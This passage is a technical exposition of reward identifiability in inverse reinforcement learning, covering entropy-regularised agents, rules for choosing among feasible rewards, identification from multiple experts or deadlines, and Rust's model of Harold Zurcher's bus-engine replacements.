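Skalse and colleagues express the same freedom as a set of changes to the reward. They call a change from R₁ to R₂ optimality-preserving if there is a function Ψ such that

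E[R₂(s, a, s′) + γΨ(s′)] ≤ Ψ(s),

with equality exactly for the actions that were optimal under R₁. Here Ψ is the new value function, and the gap between the two sides is the new shortfall. They prove that an optimal policy determines the reward up to these changes, provided that the policy takes every optimal action with positive probability. Without that condition, an agent that always moves from A might be indifferent between moving and staying. The unobserved actions could then have zero shortfall too, and the zero reward would fit again.

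An optimal agent may also never visit parts of its environment. If the two-state agent starts at B, it never goes to A, so the observer does not learn what it would do there. Skalse and colleagues show that the reward in unvisited states is then almost unconstrained, as long as going there does not become worthwhile. For example, the reward per step could be 1 for staying at B and 100 for staying at A, if moving from B to A had a reward below −890.

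### An agent whose choices are partly random

An entropy-regularised agent maximises the expected discounted sum of

r(s,a) − λ log π(a|s),

where π(a|s) is the probability of choosing action a in state s and log is the natural logarithm. The average of −log π is the entropy of the choice, which is larger when the probabilities are more even. The coefficient λ sets the size of this bonus for randomness. As λ approaches zero, the agent becomes an ordinary optimiser.

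Such an agent takes every action with some probability, and it takes better actions more often. Its choice frequencies therefore contain information about the size of the shortfalls as well as their sign. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, proved that the rewards consistent with a policy π are exactly

r(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γE[v(s′)],

where v can be any function of the state. For each choice of v there is one reward, and v is the agent's value function under it, including the entropy bonus.

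To prove this, start with a reward r and its value function v. Let Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γE[v(s′)] be the value of taking action a and behaving optimally afterwards. In state s, define

W = λ log Σₐ exp(Q(s,a)/λ) and p(a) = exp((Q(s,a) − W)/λ).

The numbers p(a) are positive and add up to 1, so they are probabilities. Since Q(s,a) = W + λ log p(a), an agent that chooses with probabilities π(a) gets

Σₐ π(a)[Q(s,a) − λ log π(a)] = W − λ Σₐ π(a) log(π(a)/p(a)).

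The last sum is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between π and p, which is zero if the two are equal and positive otherwise, so the agent's best choice is π = p and the value of the state is v(s) = W. Taking logarithms of p gives λ log π(a|s) = r(s,a) + γE[v(s′)] − v(s), which rearranges to the theorem's formula.

For the other direction, choose any v and define r by the formula. Then

exp((r(s,a) + γE[v(s′)])/λ) = π(a|s) exp(v(s)/λ).

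Summing over actions shows that v satisfies v(s) = λ log Σₐ exp((r(s,a) + γE[v(s′)])/λ), the entropy-regularised version of Bellman's equation. This equation has no other solution, because changing the values of the next states by at most Δ changes the right-hand side by at most γΔ. If the largest difference between two solutions is Δ, then Δ ≤ γΔ, so Δ must be zero. Therefore v is the value function for r, and π is the optimal policy.

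Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, credits the result to the economists Magnac and Thesmar, who established it in 2002 for models of dynamic discrete choice. In those models, the agent always takes the best action, but its payoffs include random shocks that the observer cannot see. Kang shows that λ = 1 corresponds to independent shocks with a Gumbel distribution of unit scale. An agent that likes randomness generates the same data as one that has unseen reasons for its choices, so an observer cannot tell them apart.

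### The number that remains free in each state

The shortfall d(s,a) from the optimal agent's formula is now −λ log π(a|s), which the observer can measure, unlike before. Suppose λ = 1 and the two-state agent takes its usual action (moving at A or staying at B) with probability 0.8. The shortfalls are then 0.22 for the usual action and 1.61 for the other. Even the usual action has a positive shortfall because the value of a state includes the bonus for randomness.

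The function v is still free. Here are the rewards for two choices of (v(A), v(B)):

| Action | Reward with v = (0, 0) | Reward with v = (0, 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Move from A | −0.22 | −9.22 |
| Stay at A | −1.61 | −1.61 |
| Stay at B | −0.22 | 0.78 |
| Move from B | −1.61 | 8.39 |

Under the second reward, moving from A to B gives the agent −9.22 and leaving B gives it 8.39, yet it usually moves to B and stays there. Leaving would put it back at A, and returning to B at once would bring the total to 8.39 − 0.9 × 9.22, or about 0.09. Staying for the same two steps would give about 1.48. The difference, 1.39, is the same under the first reward and equals log 4, the logarithm of the odds that the agent stays at B.

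The same thing happens in general. With n states and k actions there are nk rewards. The probabilities in each state add up to 1, so the policy supplies only n(k − 1) independent numbers, which leaves n free. One of these has little effect, because adding a constant to v only adds a constant to every reward. In the two-state example, only the difference between v(A) and v(B) changes the pattern of rewards.

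Skalse and colleagues point out that if the reward also depends on the next state, the observer has the further freedom to shift reward between an action's possible outcomes, as long as the action's expected reward stays the same.

The free function v does not affect predictions about a toll if the road stays the same. With a toll of 1 for moving from A, both rewards in the table predict that the agent's chance of moving from A falls from 80% to about 76%. The fall is small because an agent that waits at A will probably pay the toll later anyway. Both also predict that the agent will stay at B about 89% of the time, since leaving now means paying to return. The two rewards agree because subtracting the same toll from both leaves them differing only by an end-point term.

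If the dynamics change, however, the predicted behaviour depends on v. Suppose someone closes the road out of A, so that the agent stays at A whichever action it takes. Both actions then lead to the same future, so only their immediate rewards affect the choice. The agent still tries to move 80% of the time if v = (0, 0), but only about once in 2,000 times if v = (0, 10). An observer who chose v arbitrarily could therefore predict almost any probability of trying to move, even with perfect knowledge of how the agent behaved while the road was open.

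### When λ is unknown

The theorem assumes that the observer knows λ. If the observer doesn't, the scale of the reward is also undetermined, because multiplying both the rewards and λ by 10 leaves the policy unchanged. With λ = 0.1 and v = (0, 0), the two-state agent's rewards would be −0.022 and −0.161, and it would still choose its usual action 80% of the time.

An unknown λ does affect predictions about tolls. With a toll of 1, the frequency of moving from A falls to 76% if λ is 1, but to about 38% if λ is 0.1, because the toll is much larger relative to the differences in reward that matter to the second agent. To predict the response to a payment in money, the observer needs to know how much money one unit of reward is worth, which choice frequencies alone do not show.

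### Continuous states and actions

A robot arm's joint angles and torques vary continuously, so a finite table of states does not describe it. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) extends the result to very general state and action spaces. It assumes a finite horizon, no discounting, a known λ, and bounded rewards that may change from one time step to the next. Two rewards then produce the same distribution of trajectories exactly when they differ by an end-point term and by changes that affect only events of probability zero. For example, the reward for applying a torque of exactly 2 newton metres could be anything, because an agent that spreads its choices over a continuous range has zero probability of choosing that exact value. In the end-point term, the potential must be zero after the last step but can otherwise be any function of the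 state at each time step.

The same paper also covers rewards that are weighted sums of known features. Changing the weights in some directions may have no effect on behaviour. The fitting loss has zero curvature in these directions, which do not depend on the true weights. If no such directions exist and the number n of demonstrated trajectories is large enough, the squared error in the weights shrinks in proportion to 1/n. Earlier guarantees for this type of method mostly gave slower rates, proportional to 1/√n. A lower bound in the paper shows that no method can improve on the 1/n rate when the dynamics are deterministic and the model of the agent is correct.

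### Rules for choosing one reward

An algorithm that must return a single reward needs a rule for choosing one from the feasible set. Researchers generally do not agree on which rule to use, according to *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (Shehab, Tercan and Ozay, 2025). Once the environment changes, predictions made from the chosen reward may depend mainly on the rule.

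The oldest rule is to choose the reward that most clearly separates the observed actions from the alternatives. Ng and Russell wrote this rule as a linear program, and later methods also maximise a margin. Shehab and colleagues relate the rule to the economic idea of opportunity cost, in which a rational agent maximises the value of its choice relative to what it gives up. This is a reason to expect the observed action to be best, but not to expect the widest possible margin.

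The result also depends on details of the rule. Assume the two-state agent is optimal and each of the four rewards lies between −1 and 1, since otherwise scaling up the rewards would increase the margin indefinitely. If we maximise the smaller of the two shortfalls, the reward for moving from A is 1. If we maximise their sum, it is −1, because penalising the move back from A increases the shortfall from leaving B. When the road out of A is closed, the agent prefers trying to move under the first reward and is indifferent under the second.

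Another approach is to fix the reward of one action in each state. Kang proves, following Magnac and Thesmar, that this determines all the other rewards if λ is known. He describes it as a normalisation that does not restrict which preferences the model can represent. That is true as long as the dynamics stay the same, but different choices of the fixed action give different predictions when they change. For the agent that takes its usual action 80% of the time, the possibilities include:

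| Rule | Move from A | Stay at A | Stay at B | Move from B | Tries to move if the road is closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staying earns 0 in both states | 13.86 | 0 | 0 | −13.86 | almost always |
| Moving earns 0 in both states | 0 | −0.73 | 0.73 | 0 | 67% |
| v = (0, 0) | −0.22 | −1.61 | −0.22 | −1.61 | 80% |

Fixing one action's reward adds information if the observer knows what that action is worth. If the reward is set to zero only by convention, the predictions in the last column depend on that convention.

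### Priors and averages

The observer can consider the whole feasible set instead of selecting one reward by convention. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, distinguish three ways of using the set to choose a policy for a new environment. A best-case method uses any reward that fits, in the hope that it is the right one. They say this is often too optimistic, citing earlier experiments in which the resulting policies failed to generalise. A worst-case method minimises the largest loss that any reward in a bounded part of the set could cause, but this can be too cautious and is generally hard to compute. An average-case method gives each reward a weight, or prior, and minimises the average loss.

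A common prior treats all rewards between −1 and 1 as equally likely. It looks neutral, but Lazzati and Metelli prove that it can favour some policies over others before the observer has seen any behaviour. The two-state example shows how strong the effect can be. If we draw the four rewards independently and uniformly from this range, the chance that each policy is optimal is

- move at A and stay at B: 34%
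- stay at A and move at B: 34%
- move in both states: 29%
- stay in both states: 3%

Staying in both states is rarely optimal because it requires the two rewards for staying to be almost equal. With a discount factor of 0.9, even a small difference adds up over many steps and makes it worth accepting a lower reward to move once.

Lazzati and Metelli replace this prior with one that limits the values and shortfalls instead of the rewards, which makes all deterministic policies equally likely. They use it as a mathematical device and do not assume that experts' rewards follow it. The policies are equally likely only in the environment of the demonstrations and may not be in a new one.

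The average-case policy, which has the smallest average loss, is the best policy for the average reward, or centroid, of the weighted feasible set, because a policy's value is linear in the reward. With the new prior, positive and negative choices of v cancel in this average. For an optimal agent, the rescaled centroid gives 1 to the observed action and 0 to the others in every state the agent visits. For an entropy-regularised agent, the centroid is log π(a|s), which is the reward with v = (0, 0) in the example.

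This second centroid contains no more information than the policy. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that fitting a reward of the form λ log π is equivalent to fitting the policy directly by maximum likelihood. In a new environment, such a reward encourages the machine to return to the same states and repeat the same actions. When the road is closed, for example, the centroid predicts that the agent will keep trying to move 80% of the time, although its only reason for moving may have been to reach B.

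The simulations in Lazzati and Metelli's paper show the same tendency. In one, an expert on a 10 × 10 grid took a few steps to the right and stopped. In the new environment the arrow actions were reversed, so choosing "right" moved the agent left. Under the policy based on the centroid, the agent tried to repeat the demonstrated actions in the demonstrated cells. This policy closely resembled one designed to match how often the expert took each action in each state. The simulations did not score either policy against a true reward, so they are not evidence that the rule generalises well.

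The centroid is practical because it requires only demonstrations, not a model of the dynamics. For an optimal expert, the algorithm recovers the centroid exactly once the data include every state the expert visits. If the expert's choices are random, the algorithm requires more data, particularly for rare actions, because the reward depends on the logarithm of an action's frequency. After 100 visits to A, the estimated 20% frequency of staying has a standard error of 4 percentage points. That error makes the logarithm uncertain by about 0.2 for staying but only 0.05 for moving. An action that never appears in the data would have an estimated reward of minus infinity, so Lazzati and Metelli set a lower limit on the estimated frequencies.

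### Sparse rewards

Simplicity is another possible criterion, but choosing the reward with the most zeros does not give a unique answer in the two-state example when λ = 1. With two free numbers, the observer can make any two of the four rewards zero, but never three. Six rewards are therefore equally sparse, including the two that set one action's reward to zero in both states.

Shehab and colleagues look for simple rewards when the reward can change over time. One of their rules chooses the reward with the fewest changes. Their algorithm works backwards from the final time step, extending each period for as long as one constant reward can explain the policy, then starting a new period. They prove that this finds the smallest possible number of changes in polynomial time.

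The test used a 5 × 5 grid with 50 time steps and five changes of reward. Given the exact policy, the algorithm found all five changes at the right times. Given demonstrations instead, it again found all five with 8 million trajectories, but on average only 3.5 with 1 million and 1.1 with 200,000. Noise in the data makes more rewards acceptable, so the rule selects a simpler explanation than the true one.

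Their other rule selects rewards that combine as few features as possible, without specifying the features in advance. Minimising the number of features directly is difficult, so they minimise a convex approximation. They then tested whether the inferred rewards transferred to two altered grids, one with added barriers and one with "sticky" cells that the agent had trouble leaving. The table shows how well each policy predicted the behaviour of an agent with the true reward. The scores are log-likelihoods, so values closer to zero are better.

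| Policy | Grid with barriers | Grid with sticky cells |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal for the true reward | −1.250 | −1.222 |
| Optimal for the reward with few features | −1.252 | −1.244 |
| Original policy, copied unchanged | −1.285 | −1.302 |
| Dynamic inverse reinforcement learning | −1.355 | −1.278 |
| Maximum-entropy method with a constant reward | −1.324 | −1.328 |

The rule that favours few features came close to the best possible score on both grids, but the test suited it because the true reward was built from just two features. The maximum-entropy method was given the true features but could only return a reward that stayed constant over time, while the true reward changed. The results therefore support the rule when the true reward depends on few features, but they do not show that rewards usually do.

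The copied policy predicted behaviour better than the constant reward on both grids, and better than dynamic inverse reinforcement learning on the grid with barriers. Inferring a reward predicted behaviour better than copying the policy only when the assumptions used to select the reward were close enough to the truth.

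## Adding a second environment, a second discount factor or a state-only reward

Sparsity, priors and margins are ways to choose one reward from the feasible set without observing the agent further. An observer can instead shrink the set by watching agents that have the same reward but whose actions have different effects, or that discount the future differently.

### Separating present reward from future value

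An entropy-regularised agent compares actions by their immediate reward plus the discounted value of the state they lead to. In the two-state example, with λ = 1, the log odds that the agent moves from A are

r(A, move) − r(A, stay) + γ[v(B) − v(A)].

The agent moves 80% of the time, so this sum is log 4, or about 1.39. Its policy does not determine how the sum divides between the two parts. With v = (0, 0), the whole 1.39 is immediate reward. With v = (0, 10), the immediate reward for moving is −7.61, and the future value of being at B adds 9.

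Now suppose a second agent has the same reward but a discount factor of zero, so it ignores the future. It moves from A with probability 0.8 under the reward with v = (0, 0), but about 0.0005 under the reward with v = (0, 10). Its log odds equal the immediate part of the sum, so subtracting them from 1.39 and dividing by 0.9 gives v(B) − v(A) for the original agent.

Closing the road out of A would also isolate the immediate part, without a second agent.

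### The value-distinguishing condition

Cao and colleagues turned this idea into a general theorem. Two agents share a reward and a known λ, but their discount factors or transition probabilities differ. Their theorem for one environment gives an expression for the reward from each agent's policy, and the two expressions must agree:

λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γE[v(s′)] = λ log π̃(a|s) + ṽ(s) − γ̃Ẽ[ṽ(s′)].

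The tilde marks the second agent. The policies are known, so these are linear equations in the two value functions. Any two solutions differ by a pair of functions w and w̃ for which

w(s) − γE[w(s′)] = w̃(s) − γ̃Ẽ[w̃(s′)] for every state and action.

The pair of decision processes is value-distinguishing if this equation forces w or w̃ to be constant. In that case, at most one reward fits both policies, up to an added constant. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) restates the condition in terms of shaping. A change to the reward leaves both policies unchanged only if it is an end-point term in both environments, perhaps with a different potential in each.

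For the two-state example with discount factors γ and γ̃, the proof takes a few lines. Let D = w(B) − w(A) and D̃ = w̃(B) − w̃(A). The equations for staying are

- at A: (1 − γ)w(A) = (1 − γ̃)w̃(A)
- at B: (1 − γ)w(B) = (1 − γ̃)w̃(B)

Let D = w(A) − w(B) and D̃ = w̃(A) − w̃(B). Subtracting the equation for staying at B from the equation for staying at A gives (1 − γ)D = (1 − γ̃)D̃. The equation for moving from A to B is w(A) − γw(B) = w̃(A) − γ̃w̃(B), and subtracting the equation for staying at A from it gives γD = γ̃D̃. Adding the two results gives D = D̃, so (γ − γ̃)D = 0. If the discount factors differ, D must be zero, so w and w̃ are both constant.

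Cao and colleagues also tested the theorem numerically on a randomly generated problem with 10 states and 5 actions. They gave the fitting procedure the exact policies and transition probabilities, and started it from six random points. Given only the policy for a discount factor of 0.95, every fit reproduced that policy almost perfectly but returned a wrong reward. When they added the policy for a discount factor of 0.25, the fits recovered the true reward up to a constant, with errors about ten times smaller than before.

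### When the second agent adds little

The proof divides by γ − γ̃, so a small difference between the discount factors makes the answer very sensitive to errors in the data. Suppose the true reward is the one with v = (0, 0), so that both agents choose their usual action 80% of the time. With 10,000 observed choices by each agent in each state, the best estimate of v(B) − v(A) has a standard error of about 0.025/(γ − γ̃). This is about 0.03 for discount factors of 0.9 and 0, but 2.5 for 0.9 and 0.89. An error of 2.5 changes the predicted chance that a short-sighted agent leaves A from 80% to 30% or 97%, depending on the error's direction.

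Similar environments cause the same trouble. If the road out of A is closed, the equation that determines v(B) − v(A) multiplies it by 0.9. If the road fails only one time in a hundred, the multiplier is 0.009. The theorem holds in both cases, but the observer needs far more data in the second. Cao and colleagues suggest measuring this sensitivity by the ratio of the largest to the second-smallest singular value of the system of equations. The smallest is always zero because the observer can never determine the constant in the reward.

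The definition of a value-distinguishing pair is awkward to check directly. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, replaced it with an equivalent test on the rank of a matrix. For each action a, the matrix has a block of rows

(I − γ₁T¹ₐ, I − γ₂T²ₐ),

where T¹ₐ and T²ₐ hold the transition probabilities in the two environments. With n states, the reward is identified up to a constant exactly when the rank is 2n − 1. For two discount factors in a single environment, it is enough to check that the differences between the actions' transition matrices, stacked together, have rank n − 1.

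A small change in a matrix's entries can change its rank, so a rank test on estimated transition probabilities may give the wrong answer. Rolland and colleagues therefore prove a version that allows for estimation error. If each transition matrix has an error of at most ε and there are k actions, the true matrix passes the test whenever the second-smallest singular value of the estimated one exceeds ε√(2k) times the larger discount factor. In the two-state example, this allows an error of up to about 0.45 when the discount factors are 0.9 and 0, but only about 0.004 when they are 0.9 and 0.89.

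The test succeeded easily on artificial problems. For environments with 18 states, 5 actions and random transitions, the matrix had the required rank of 35 in all 100 trials. On a grid of 100 cells, two experts with the same discount factor were enough when random drift affected 40% of one expert's moves and 20% of the other's.

### Environments chosen by an experimenter

An agent that always takes its best action reveals less in each environment than a partly random one, but a series of well-chosen environments can make up for this. For example, the agent might choose between staying forever in a middling state and entering a lottery that leads to the best state with probability p and to the worst state otherwise. The value of p at which it switches to the lottery is the middling state's position on the scale from worst to best. If each environment sets p at the midpoint of the remaining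 range of possible positions, each choice halves that range, so ten environments locate the state to within a thousandth of the scale.

Amin and Singh (2016) and Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017) studied observers who could choose environments for a demonstrator. According to Cao and colleagues' summary, suitably chosen environments identify a state-only reward up to a shift and a change of scale. The scale remains undetermined because there is no known λ to fix it.

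Some parts of a reward can't be identified from behaviour in any environment. Suppose the courier earns 5 more on every trip when it rains. The courier can't influence the weather, so the bonus never affects a choice. Rolland and colleagues prove that no number of experts is enough to identify the reward up to a constant if some part of the state evolves independently of the actions and the rest of the state. They note that such variables are common in economic models, where they can represent customer demand or stock prices.

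An observer has to account for the rain bonus to tell whether the courier would rather work in a wetter town, but not to predict the courier's routes.

### Rewards that ignore actions

An observer with only one policy can still identify the reward by assuming it depends only on the state. In the two-state example, r(A, move) and r(A, stay) are then equal, so the log odds of 1.39 must come entirely from the difference in discounted future value. This gives v(B) − v(A) = 1.39/0.9, or about 1.54. Comparing the rewards for staying in each state also gives r(B) − r(A) ≈ 1.54.

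Unlike the unrestricted problem, this version has a real existence test. A state-only reward exists only if some function v satisfies

λ log[π(a|s)/π(a₀|s)] = γ(Eₐ[v(s′)] − Eₐ₀[v(s′)])

for every state s and action a, where a₀ is any fixed action. In the example, the chance that the agent chooses to go to B must be the same from both states. It is 80% from each, so the policy passes. If the agent stayed at B 90% of the time but still moved from A 80% of the time, no state-only reward would fit.

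When a state-only reward exists, it is unique up to a constant if and only if constants are the only functions v whose expected next value, in each state, is the same for every action. This is the same as the rank test for two discount factors. If the dynamics are deterministic, we can link any two states that the agent can reach in one step from a common state. The reward is then unique up to a constant exactly when chains of these links connect all the states.

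A courier who spends every morning at one of several depots and every evening at one of several lodgings fails this condition, because no morning state is linked to an evening state. With a discount factor of 0.9, we could add 9 to the reward of every depot and subtract 10 from the reward of every lodging without changing the courier's choices, because the two changes cancel over each day (9 − 0.9 × 10 = 0).

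State-only rewards became a popular choice for transfer after Fu, Luo and Levine introduced adversarial inverse reinforcement learning in 2018. They learned rewards from demonstrations, changed the dynamics, and trained new policies on the learned rewards. They moved the barrier in a maze in one test and disabled two legs of a simulated four-legged robot in another. State-only rewards produced useful behaviour after the change, while rewards that could depend on actions did not. Cao and colleagues later found that the accompanying theorem's condition on the actions was imprecise and, on some readings, too weak. Their chain of links is a corrected version of that condition.

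The restriction helps only if the true reward satisfies it, and passing the existence test does not show that it does. The two-state policy passes, but it is also consistent with the reward with v = (0, 10), which depends heavily on actions. If that is the true reward, a short-sighted agent almost never leaves A, but someone using the state-only reward would predict that it leaves half the time.

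Restricting the reward to depend only on the state also doesn't guarantee good transfer, even when the true reward has that form. In the altered grids of Shehab and colleagues, the true reward depended only on the state, as did the rewards from both older methods. The rule favouring few features still performed better than both, although it allowed the reward to depend on actions. One of the older methods was also handicapped by a constant reward.

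### A known deadline

A single agent with a deadline behaves like several agents that plan over different lengths of time. Its last decision depends only on immediate reward, and each earlier decision takes one more future step into account. If the reward does not change over time, comparing these decisions separates immediate reward from future value.

Suppose the two-state agent makes a fixed number of decisions and receives no reward for the state it finishes in. Under the reward with v = (0, 0), it moves from A 80% of the time at every step. Under the reward with v = (0, 10), it does the same at every step except the last, when the chance of moving falls to about 0.05%. An observer who missed the last decision could not tell the two rewards apart.

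The observer must also know the reward for the final state. If an agent with the v = (0, 10) reward received an extra 10 for finishing at B, its choices would match those of the v = (0, 0) agent at every step, including the last. Linear controllers with a deadline and an unknown terminal cost have the same ambiguity.

*Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Shiragur and colleagues, 2021) gives conditions for identifying rewards in deterministic environments. In these environments, an entropy-regularised agent's trajectory probabilities determine each trajectory's total reward, up to a constant for each starting point. The individual rewards must then be worked out from the totals. If the agent can get from any state and action to any other, a long enough horizon makes this possible exactly when the lengths of all closed loops have no common factor greater than 1. The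 rewards of the courier who alternates between depots and lodgings again can't be identified, because every loop has an even length.

A single action that leaves the agent where it is creates a loop of length 1 and so satisfies the condition. Kim and colleagues give the example of a neuroscientist who wants to infer what mice value from their paths through a maze with cheese and traps. They advise designing the maze so that a mouse can stay still.

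Cao and colleagues extended the result to random transitions and to any known final reward. Their main condition uses one list for each possible sequence of actions, giving the expected discounted number of visits to each state. If the agent can be in any state at the final decision, the reward is identified up to a constant exactly when these lists have rank n, the number of states. For the two-state agent starting at A with two decisions, staying first gives the list (1.9, 0) and moving first gives (1, 0.9). These lists are linearly independent, so two decisions are enough.

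However, the method can fail when transitions are random. Kim and colleagues describe an environment in which every action leads to a uniformly random state. Even if one state's reward is 10 higher than the others', the agent can't steer towards it, so it acts exactly as if all states had the same reward.

### Transfer without full identification

An observer may not need to identify the reward to predict behaviour in a particular new environment. Rolland and colleagues show that every reward that fits two experts will produce the right policy in a third environment if and only if watching an expert there would not narrow the set of rewards any further. They express this condition as another comparison of ranks, so an observer who knows the dynamics can check it before deployment.

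One consequence is that two experts who share an environment but have different discount factors are enough to predict the behaviour of an expert with any third discount factor, provided that the transition matrix of some action commutes with those of all the others. An action that reliably leaves the state unchanged meets this condition, because its matrix is the identity. The algebra of the two-state proof shows that the reward is then determined up to the addition of a function of the state whose expected value no action can change. Adding such a function does not affect choices at any discount factor.

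Rolland and colleagues tested transfer on a grid where wind pushed the agent an extra step. The wind direction was part of the state, and the agent couldn't influence it, so the reward was not identifiable. Each additional expert, up to the fourth, worked under a different distribution of winds and narrowed the set of possible rewards. A fifth did not narrow it further, and any reward that fitted the four experts gave the optimal policy under new wind distributions. Rolland and colleagues conjecture that the number of experts needed depends on how many directions the wind can take.

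The other test used a standard economic model of a firm that chooses how much to invest while its productivity varies at random. The model had 400 states, from 20 levels each of capital and productivity. Two versions of the firm, with productivity shocks of size 0.02 and 0.04, gave a matrix of rank 552, short of the 799 needed for identification. The condition for transfer still held for a third version with shocks of 0.6, and the inferred reward predicted that firm's behaviour.

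In the same model, the reward became identifiable when the observer also knew that it was a weighted sum of sales, remaining capital and investment. The behaviour of two firms was then enough to determine the weights exactly. This also fixed the constant, because no combination of these three quantities is the same in every state. The result depends on having the right list of quantities, as it did for controllers with a restricted class of costs.

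### Opponents who respond to the observer

In a strategic setting, the observer's own behaviour is part of the environment. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi, 2026) studies a leader who commits to a policy and a follower who responds to it. In one example, the leader is a ranger choosing patrols and the follower is a poacher deciding where to hunt. The leader wants to learn the follower's reward to choose a better policy.

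Observing responses to one fixed policy may not be enough to determine a reward. Suppose a ranger patrols a reserve half the time, and staying at home is worth 0 to each of two poachers. The first values a visit at 2 without a patrol and 0 with one, and the second at 6 without a patrol and −4 with one. A visit is worth 1 on average to both, so with λ = 1 both go 73% of the time. If the ranger patrols 80% of the time, the first still goes 60% of the time but the second only 12%.

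Bergerault and colleagues prove that in some games this ambiguity limits how well the leader can do, however much data it collects. For any fixed policy the leader might observe, no algorithm can guarantee that its loss will fall below a certain positive level more than half the time.

The paper's remedy is to vary the leader's policy deliberately. After each response, the algorithm estimates the follower's reward and chooses the policy whose next response should be most informative. For a reward with d unknown weights, the leader's expected loss after K responses shrinks roughly in proportion to √(d/K), so halving the loss takes about four times as many responses. The paper proves that no method can improve on this rate by more than logarithmic factors. The guarantee also requires an initial exploration phase, whose length grows exponentially with the size of the follower's rewards relative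 to the randomness of its choices.

In simulations of an anti-poaching game with 50 random seeds, the active method roughly matched or beat all the alternatives, including some that had the advantage of observing play at an equilibrium a real ranger would not know in advance.

### Does the reward stay the same?

All these methods assume that the reward stays fixed while something else changes. If the reward could change freely between environments, each policy would have its own unknown value function, and the second policy would not help us identify the reward behind the first. The experiments with a push on the spring relied on a similar assumption about how the Lagrangian changed.

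People may not satisfy this assumption. Someone who drives carefully in town and fast on a motorway may be pursuing one goal under different conditions, or may want different things in the two places. If the experts are several people, they would also have to share the same tastes while differing in patience or circumstances. Rolland and colleagues suggest following one person through a changing environment, which avoids differences between people, though that person's tastes may still change. They also acknowledge that experimental results often contradict simple reward functions and show behavioural biases.

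Economists have a practical reason for accepting the assumption. Cao and colleagues cite Robert Lucas's 1976 argument that decision rules change systematically when government policy changes, which makes past behaviour a poor guide to the effects of a new policy. Preferences can be a better guide even if they aren't perfectly stable, as long as they change less than behaviour does.

The data can also partly check the assumptions that the agents share a reward and that the model of how they choose is right. Two policies on Cao and colleagues' test problem contain 80 independent numbers, while a common reward has 49 unknowns if we ignore the constant. So 49 of the numbers determine the reward, and the other 31 must be consistent with it. The two-state example has one such check. If two agents differ only in their discount factors, the gap between their log odds of going to B must be the same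 from A as from B. If it isn't, at least one of the assumptions is wrong.

But some changes in the reward pass the check. Suppose the short-sighted agent gets 1 more than the patient agent whenever it chooses to go to B, from either state. Its log odds of going to B rise by 1 in both states, so the two gaps still match. The observer would find a common reward that fits both agents perfectly, but would underestimate v(B) − v(A) for the patient agent by about 1.1.

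## A bus manager's engine replacements

Harold Zurcher was superintendent of maintenance at the bus company in Madison, Wisconsin. Each month he decided whether to keep or replace each bus's engine. Rust (1987), in *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines*, used ten years of these decisions to infer the costs Zurcher was trying to keep down. Rust called this the "inverse" of the usual problem of finding the best replacement rule. The paper became a model for later work on dynamic discrete choice.

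### The records and the model

Zurcher supplied records for 162 buses, with monthly odometer readings and a diary of repairs. Rust fitted the model to the 104 most recently bought, which gave 8,156 monthly observations but only 60 engine replacements.

The state is the mileage x since the last replacement, sorted into 90 bands of 5,000 miles. The rewards of the two actions are

- keep: −c(x) + ε₀
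- replace: −RC − c(0) + ε₁

Here c(x) is the monthly running cost, including the goodwill lost when a bus breaks down, and RC is the cost of a replacement engine.

Without the random terms ε₀ and ε₁, the best policy would be to replace every engine at the same mileage, but Zurcher replaced engines at mileages from about 82,000 to 387,000. The random terms stand for things that Zurcher knew but that are missing from the records, such as a driver's report that a bus was running smoothly or a workshop with no free bay. If Rust had instead added an error to the optimal rule, the model would describe a manager who works out the best decision and then departs from it at random. Rust assumed that the random terms follow a Gumbel distribution and that, given the mileage, they are independent from month to month. Zurcher's choice probabilities then have the same form as those of an entropy-regularised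 agent with λ = 1.

Rust first estimated how fast mileage accumulates. The 37 buses bought in 1975 stayed in the same mileage band in 39% of months, moved up one band in 60% and moved up two in 1%. He then estimated the costs with the nested fixed point algorithm, which has two loops. For each trial set of costs, the inner loop solves Bellman's equation for all 90 bands and computes the probability of replacement in each. The outer loop adjusts the costs to make the observed decisions more probable.

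The estimate of RC for the 1975 buses was 10.1 in the units of the random terms, assuming a linear running cost and a monthly discount factor of 0.9999. The actual cost of a replacement averaged $7,513, which sets the dollar value of one unit. At that conversion, each additional 5,000 miles added about $1.70 to the monthly running cost.

Rust assumed several parts of this model instead of inferring them from the manager's choices. He fixed the discount factor and the distribution of the random terms, set c(0) to zero, and gave engine replacement the same average reward at every mileage. The independence assumption was testable, and the data from the 1975 buses were consistent with it, but the data from the newer buses were not.

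### Far-sighted or myopic?

Rust also fitted the model with a discount factor of zero. This describes a myopic manager, who replaces an engine only when this month's saving justifies the whole price. The table compares the two fits for the 1975 buses under several shapes for the running cost. The scores are log-likelihoods, so a higher number means the model makes the observed decisions more probable.

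| Running cost c(x) | Far-sighted (γ = 0.9999) | Myopic (γ = 0) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperbolic | −165.42 | −174.02 | 8.60 |
| Straight line | −163.58 | −165.46 | 1.87 |
| Square root | −163.40 | −164.14 | 0.75 |
| Cubic | −162.89 | −162.99 | 0.10 |
| Any function | −138.56 | −138.56 | 0 |

With a straight-line cost, the observed decisions are about six and a half times as probable under the far-sighted model as under the myopic one, and the test of myopia has a p-value of 0.053. With a cubic cost the two models fit almost equally well, and with an unrestricted cost they fit identically. Rust could not reject any of these cost shapes in his tests, so the data do not determine which row of the table is correct.

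For the newer buses, the p-value with a straight-line cost was 0.029. Pooling all 104 buses gives a much smaller p-value, about 0.00035 (the paper prints 0.0035), but another of Rust's tests rejects the assumption that the groups share the same costs. Ferrall (2021), in *Was Harold Zurcher Myopic After All?*, rebuilt the mileage data from the original files and got 0.078 instead of 0.053 for the 1975 buses. The abstract of Ferrall's replication data, which cover all six of Rust's main myopia tests, describes the p-values as essentially the same as the originals. Either way, the decisions alone give only modest evidence that Zurcher looked ahead.

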